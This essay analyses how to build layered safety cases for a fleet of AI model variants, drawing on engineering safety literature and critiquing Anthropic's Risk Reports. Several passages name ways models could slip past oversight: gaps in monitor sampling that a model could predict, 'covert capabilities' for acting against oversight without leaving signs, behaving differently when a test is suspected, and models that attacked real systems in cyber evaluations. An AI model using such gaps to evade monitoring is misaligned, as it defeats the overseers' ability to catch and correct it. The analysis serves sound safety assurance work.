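|---|---|---|
| Shared | The list of hazards covers the realistic routes to the severe outcome | Risk identification report; expert consultation; records of incidents at other companies |
| Shared | Nobody tampered with the base model's training | Records of where the data came from; access logs; searches for hidden triggers |
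| Shared | The tests draw out what the base model can do | Reports by outside testers who tried several ways of eliciting dangerous abilities |
| Shared | The base model behaves in use as it does in tests | Tests built from real tasks; a comparison of its behaviour when it does and does not seem to suspect a test |
| Shared | The marking software recognises failures | Known failures planted among the results |
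| Shared | The monitor catches at least a stated share of harmful actions | Replays of known misbehaviour; outside testers' attempts to get past it |
| Shared | The monitor runs on every route by which anyone can use a variant | An inventory of routes; a harmless test request on each route every day |
| Shared | Nobody can steal or alter the weights | Attempted break-ins by hired testers; access logs; regular checks of the hashes |
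| Difference | The list of the variant's differences from the base is complete | Training logs; configuration files; records of permitted tools and users |
| Difference | Those differences, taken together, keep the variant's risk within its share | Tests of the variant itself, including on subjects unrelated to its training |
| Fleet-wide | The variants' shares and the allowance for joint harm add up to at most 1% | The division of the limit; pooled test results; counts of tasks |
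| Fleet-wide | The variants cannot influence one another enough to exceed the allowance for joint harm | An inventory of shared services; marker tests; trials with groups of agents |
| Fleet-wide | Staff can find and withdraw every copy soon enough after the first serious attempt | A register of running copies; timed drills; customers' plans for doing without the models |
| Fleet-wide | Any change that breaks an assumption triggers a reassessment before it takes effect | Change records; an audit of past changes |

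The developer could set aside 0.2% for harm that several variants cause together and divide the other 0.8% equally among the variants. Each variant's share is then 0.04% a year, or one failure in 2.5 billion tasks. If no share is exceeded, the total risk is at most 1% by the union bound.

The evidence would probably be weakest for the claims that the base model behaves in use as it does in tests and that the variants cannot influence one another too much. A reviewer with limited time should start with those.

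### From 200 claims to 48

Suppose the developer had written 20 separate cases, each with the eight shared claims and the two difference claims, for a total of 200 claims. If the assessor is 99% sure of each claim and treats them all as independent, the chance that all are true is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

But the eight shared claims are the same in every case, so a claim like "the monitor catches 99% of harmful actions" has only one chance of being wrong, even if it appears in 20 documents. Counting each shared claim once leaves 8 + (20 × 2) = 48 claims, and 0.99^48 is about 62%. Adding up the 1% doubts now guarantees at least a 52% chance that every claim is true, whereas with 200 claims it guaranteed nothing.

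The rise from 13% to 62% corrects for counting the same doubts more than once, and doesn't mean the models have become safer. If the claims really are the same, the chance that all 200 statements are true was always 62%. Adding the four fleet-wide claims, which the separate cases left out, lowers it to 59%.

Sharing claims also changes what happens when one turns out to be false. The table compares this design with a fleet in which every variant has its own base model, monitor and security, so the eight claims are separate. A case "fails" if any of its ten claims is false, although the variant may still be safe.

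| | Everything separate | Eight claims shared |
|---|---|---|
| Number of claims | 200 | 48 |
| Chance that every claim is true | 13% | 62% |
| Chance that a particular variant's case fails | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Average number of cases that fail | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Chance that all 20 cases fail | Less than one in 10^20 | 7.7% |

The shared design leaves the customer of any one variant no better off. For the developer, it raises the chance that all 20 safety cases hold, but it also makes it far more likely that all 20 fail on the same day.

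Most of the doubt about the all-models claim comes from the 40 difference claims, because there are so many of them. If the developer became certain of all eight shared claims, confidence in the all-models claim would rise only from 62% to 67%. Raising confidence in each difference claim to 99.9% instead would bring it to 89%. For a single customer, most of the doubt comes from the shared claims, which make up eight of the ten claims behind that customer's variant.

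A developer can understate the number of claims in a safety case by wording a claim so vaguely that it seems to be shared. If engineers tune the monitor's alarm threshold separately for each of 20 variants, "the monitor works" is 20 claims. The shared claim should then cover only the common software, and each variant's list of differences should include its threshold.

### Modules and the contracts between them

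Engineers were dividing large safety cases into parts long before language models. Kelly's *Managing Complex Safety Cases* calls these parts modules and sets out what each should show the others. Each module should show its objectives, its evidence, the context it assumes and what it relies on elsewhere, including any argument that another module must support.

Two modules fit together when one establishes something that the other needs, and when their evidence and assumptions are consistent. The engineers then record the agreement as a contract, an idea Kelly takes from software design. For the invented fleet's monitor, a contract might read:

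- Guarantee: the monitor stops at least 99% of each variant's harmful actions.
- Condition: it sees every action before the action takes effect.
- Condition: the variant uses only tools on an approved list.
- Condition: the fleet performs no more than 100,000 tasks a day.

If the developer replaces the monitor and the new one meets the same guarantee under the same conditions, the arguments about the 20 variants can stay as they are. If one variant gains an unlisted tool, only that variant breaks the contract. Kelly cites this ability to isolate changes as one of the main reasons for using modules.

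The words "each variant's" matter because a monitor could stop 99% of the fleet's harmful actions and still miss every one by the variant that controls equipment for power companies, if that variant accounted for only 1% of the fleet's harmful actions.

Kelly warns that safety is a property of the whole system, so sound modules may not combine into a sound case. Each team may examine its own module while nobody examines the interactions, or two teams may each assume that the other is handling a hazard. In the fleet, the team responsible for a variant might let it send email because they expect the monitor to check the messages, when the monitor's designers never planned for email.

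The closest parallel in Kelly's paper is integrated modular avionics, in which one computing system runs several aircraft functions that used to have their own hardware. Kelly prefers to divide the safety case into modules that follow the structure of the computer. Justifying every possible configuration takes too much work for all but the smallest systems, and justifying a single configuration means writing a new safety case after every change. Kelly also adds modules for the shared infrastructure, because a fault in shared memory can spread from one function to another. A fleet that shares a monitor and a file store needs modules for that infrastructure too.

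### Product lines and templates

The European railway standard CENELEC 50129 has a scheme that suits product lines, which are families of products that a manufacturer builds from common parts with planned differences. As Kelly describes it, the standard distinguishes three kinds of safety case. The first covers a generic product, such as a machine that moves the rails at a junction. The second covers a class of uses, such as that machine in a particular type of junction. The third covers one actual installation and refers back to the other two. The standard also reserves part of every safety case for related safety cases, where the writer must show how the system meets the conditions they impose.

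This suggests making some claims at a level between the single variant and the whole fleet. If the 20 variants fall into four groups of five, with one group serving hospitals, the developer might argue one claim per group instead of one per variant. The number of claims drops from 48 to 32, and the chance that all are true rises to about 72%. As before, the reduction is justified only if the five hospitals use their variants in the same way.

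Customers who adapt a model need something similar. Kelly describes vendors of safety-critical software who sell "certification packs" of raw evidence, and compares them to a builder who hands over the materials and tells the buyer to build the house. He wants vendors to supply a partial safety case instead, with ready-made arguments and explicit assumptions. A company that sells access to a base model is in the same position.

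Lee and colleagues offer ready-made structures for AI safety cases. They distinguish a template, which lays out a whole argument, from a pattern, which handles one recurring problem. Their four patterns deal with abilities that a developer discovers only by testing, comparisons with an existing system when no correct answer is available, updates to a deployed model, and decisions that depend on a risk threshold. In their scheme, a difference claim is mostly a comparative argument, and the pattern for updates fits it best.

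If the developer uses one template for all 20 variants, a reviewer can compare the answers line by line and notice when one is missing. But staff may fill in the template carefully for the first variant and then copy the answers to the other 19. Lee and colleagues also propose a registry of approved cases. For a fleet, its most useful entry would be a record of which variants rely on which version of each shared claim.

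### The objection to dividing the case

Feakins and colleagues object to how AI researchers divide up safety cases, citing a proposal by Hilton and colleagues that includes a separate "pretraining safety case". They argue that the stages of development affect one another, and that splitting them up loses the main benefit of a safety case, which is that it makes someone evaluate the system as a whole. The objection seems right about flaws that look harmless at one stage. A gap in the training data may matter only after a customer connects the model to a particular tool, and neither the training team nor the customer would see the link alone.

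Kelly's paper, from the same university and much the same tradition, contains a partial reply. For decades, British defence standards have required a separate software safety case as a subordinate part of the case for the whole system. Feakins and colleagues themselves say that safety cases may include analyses of individual components. So the dispute is more about whether anyone still argues that the whole system is safe than about whether the case can be divided. A developer who writes 100 pages on the shared claims and one page on the fleet-wide claims would deserve the criticism.

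They also object to Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that safety case arguments could become concrete standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its setting. The same objection applies to templates if reviewers start to treat a completed form as proof.

Feakins and colleagues read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for systems with low capability. They suggest instead that a safe organisation matters more when a system is more capable and less transparent. The whole fleet also shares the same organisation. The claim that the monitor runs on every route depends on the habits of the engineers who open new routes, so one careless habit can affect all 20 variants.

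### What Anthropic's Risk Reports claim

Anthropic's published documents come closest to a layered case for a real fleet. The company publishes a system card with each new model and, since February 2026, Risk Reports that cover its models together. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective 8 July) calls for a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly deployed on a stated date, plus any internal model that the company decides could pose significantly greater risks, from misalignment or automated research, than those in earlier reports.

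The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes itself as an assessment of the company's activities as a whole, "not scoped to a single AI model". Its summary gives four ratings.

| Risk | Models it examines most closely | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model with powerful access | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
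| Known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Very low but not negligible |
| New kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Claude Opus 4.6 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

These ratings are fleet-wide claims about severe outcomes, closer to the fault-tolerant claim than to a claim about each model. They include no numbers, although Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". A reader cannot tell whether "very low" means one in 100 or one in a million. Nor can anyone calculate how many more models the company could release before the rating would have to change.

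For three of the four risks, the analysis concentrates on Opus 4.6, the most capable model at the time, and the summary covers other models briefly or not at all. An inability argument for the strongest model extends to the others, since a weaker model presumably cannot do what the strongest one cannot, but arguments about safeguards or behaviour do not, because a weaker model may have fewer safeguards or behave worse.

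The report's analysis of known weapons reflects this. It examines Opus 4.6 as the most capable model under Anthropic's stricter protections, and Sonnet 4 as the most capable under the lighter ones. Choosing the strongest model in each group with the same safeguards is a sound way to cover a fleet with few analyses. The report also has separate sections on the alignment of two variants, a version of Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and Claude Gov, a version of Sonnet 4.5.

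The policy lets Anthropic analyse similar models together "with appropriate justification for any such groupings". That justification is a difference claim, much like the one in the European rule on similar models, but the policy includes no test of similarity. In its earlier pilot report on Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) concluded that the analysis could also cover Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Those two later models therefore needed their own arguments, even though Haiku is the smallest model in its family.

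### From "very low" to "low"

Between the first two Risk Reports, Anthropic reassessed a single model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, rated the risk as very low, but higher than for previous models.

The second Risk Report appeared on 14 August and described Anthropic's models as of 15 July, so it did not cover Claude Opus 5, which the company released between those dates. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the report raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. It said its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it had raised the rating because it was less certain of them.

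The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. The report divides the misalignment risk it covers into three parts:

- misalignment that Anthropic already knows about
- unknown severe misalignment that would show up across many situations
- unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations

For each part, it multiplies the probability that the misalignment occurs by the expected harm if it does, and by the share of that harm the company fails to prevent. Adding the three products correctly gives the total, as thezvi accepts, but he doubts that anyone can measure the terms.

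The report also claims that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low. If so, thezvi points out, the total risk must be at least low, not "very low", because a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. This mistake is easy to make when the ratings are words, because nobody has to add them up.

The argument also depends heavily on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to act against the company's oversight without leaving signs. The report concedes that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. An assessor who counted those claims as independent support would be far too confident, because discovering that the models have such capabilities could invalidate most of those claims at once.

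### Eleven months without classifiers

The August report also disclosed that a shared claim had been false for almost a year. Anthropic runs classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on the platforms through which outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. According to the report, many of the companies that hired these people could not have screened out even less sophisticated attackers.

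A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of suspicious requests. The two safeguards look separate on a diagram, but they had a common cause of failure, and because the logging was off, reviewers received no sign that anything was missing.

Testing the models or the classifiers would not have found this gap, because neither was faulty. The coverage claim, that the classifiers run wherever people can reach the models, was false. Sending a harmless test request through every route each day would have exposed the gap at once, but only if the list of routes had included the contractor platforms, which it did not. Anthropic now says that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The oversight therefore began with an incomplete list of hazards, and the claim that such a list is complete is also a shared claim.

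Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 examine everything the contractors had written. Of the 1,197 transcripts it flagged as high risk, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from deliberate testing, and 62 from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic judges it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger in the world. That may well be right, but it depends on how often Sonnet 5 misses dangerous content. If one exchange in a million had been seriously harmful, there would have been about 133 to find.

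Anthropic retroactively raised its February rating for this risk from "very low" to "low". It also said that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. To see how large that effect can be, suppose an assessor has signed eight shared claims. She thinks there is a 90% chance that her signatures are reliable, in which case each claim has a 99% chance of being true, and a 10% chance that they are unreliable, in which case each has a 90% chance. She then learns that one claim is false. This is ten times as likely if her signatures are unreliable, so the chance that they are unreliable rises from 10% to 53%. The chance that the other seven claims are all true falls from 89% to 69%, although she has learned nothing about them directly.

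### What outside reviewers found

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the February report's claim as covering "Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable Anthropic model", so METR also reads the report as reasoning from the most capable model to less capable ones. METR concluded that the report does not adequately support its finding of very low risk. It published an original and an updated review, and the updated one took account of changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

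The sharpest criticism of the shared monitoring came from Congress, after Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In a letter, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began to check its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office wrote that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

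Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a response that extends beyond the models involved. The company now monitors most other internal use of its frontier agents, and it is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices.

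Monitoring coverage still has gaps. According to thezvi, one monitor reads a quarter of the potentially important actions by common coding agents, while another part of the system samples only 0.2% of some other traffic from agents that use tools. If that traffic contained 100 harmful attempts and nothing else flagged them, there would be only an 18% chance that the sample included at least one. Anthropic acknowledges that a model that understood its situation well enough could predict some of the gaps. The monitors are also Claude models, so they may share blind spots with the models they watch.

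The misalignment argument rests on a list of eight routes to catastrophe. thezvi also objects that a developer that names eight routes and prepares for each has learned little about how well it would handle a ninth. He suggests that such a list would be better evidence if the developer had designed its safeguards without seeing it, just as researchers hold back a test set during training.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some oversight of the company, can request an outside review of a Risk Report, but it did not request one for the August edition. Instead, the company published a review by an instance of Mythos 5, one of the models under assessment. The review criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record supports, and Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the review, but a model from the fleet is a poor substitute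 for an independent reviewer.

### When to reassess one variant and when to reassess all

A layered case lets the developer limit the work after a change, provided that it knows which layer the change affects.

| Event | What the developer reassesses |
|---|---|
| One variant gets further training, a new tool or a new kind of user | That variant's difference claims, and any contract it may now break |
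| The developer adds a variant, or the workload exceeds the limit | The division of the 1%, the claims about interaction and the new variant |
| Two variants gain access to the same file store | The claims about interaction |
| The developer replaces the monitor | The shared claims about monitoring, then every variant if the new monitor does not meet the old contract |
| A jailbreak works on one variant | All 20, beginning with the same prompt on the other 19 |
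| The base model turns out to recognise tests | All 20, because the test results may no longer support any of the cases |
| Any variant makes a serious attempt at the severe outcome | All 20, while the fleet is out of service |

When staff do not know why a variant failed, they should treat the cause as shared until they can show otherwise. If half of each variant's risk comes from causes that affect the whole fleet, a developer who always blamed the individual variant would be wrong about half the time. Wrongly assuming a shared cause wastes only the minutes it takes to try one prompt on 19 more models, while wrongly blaming the variant leaves every customer exposed to the shared flaw.

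Anthropic's policy has narrower triggers. It promises an analysis between Risk Reports when the company publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Neither trigger covers the failure of a safeguard that many existing models share, and the policy says the company will generally report such a failure in a later Risk Report. The classifier gap ended in April, but the rating it affected was not corrected until August. A rule that reopened the case whenever a shared claim proved false would have shortened that delay.
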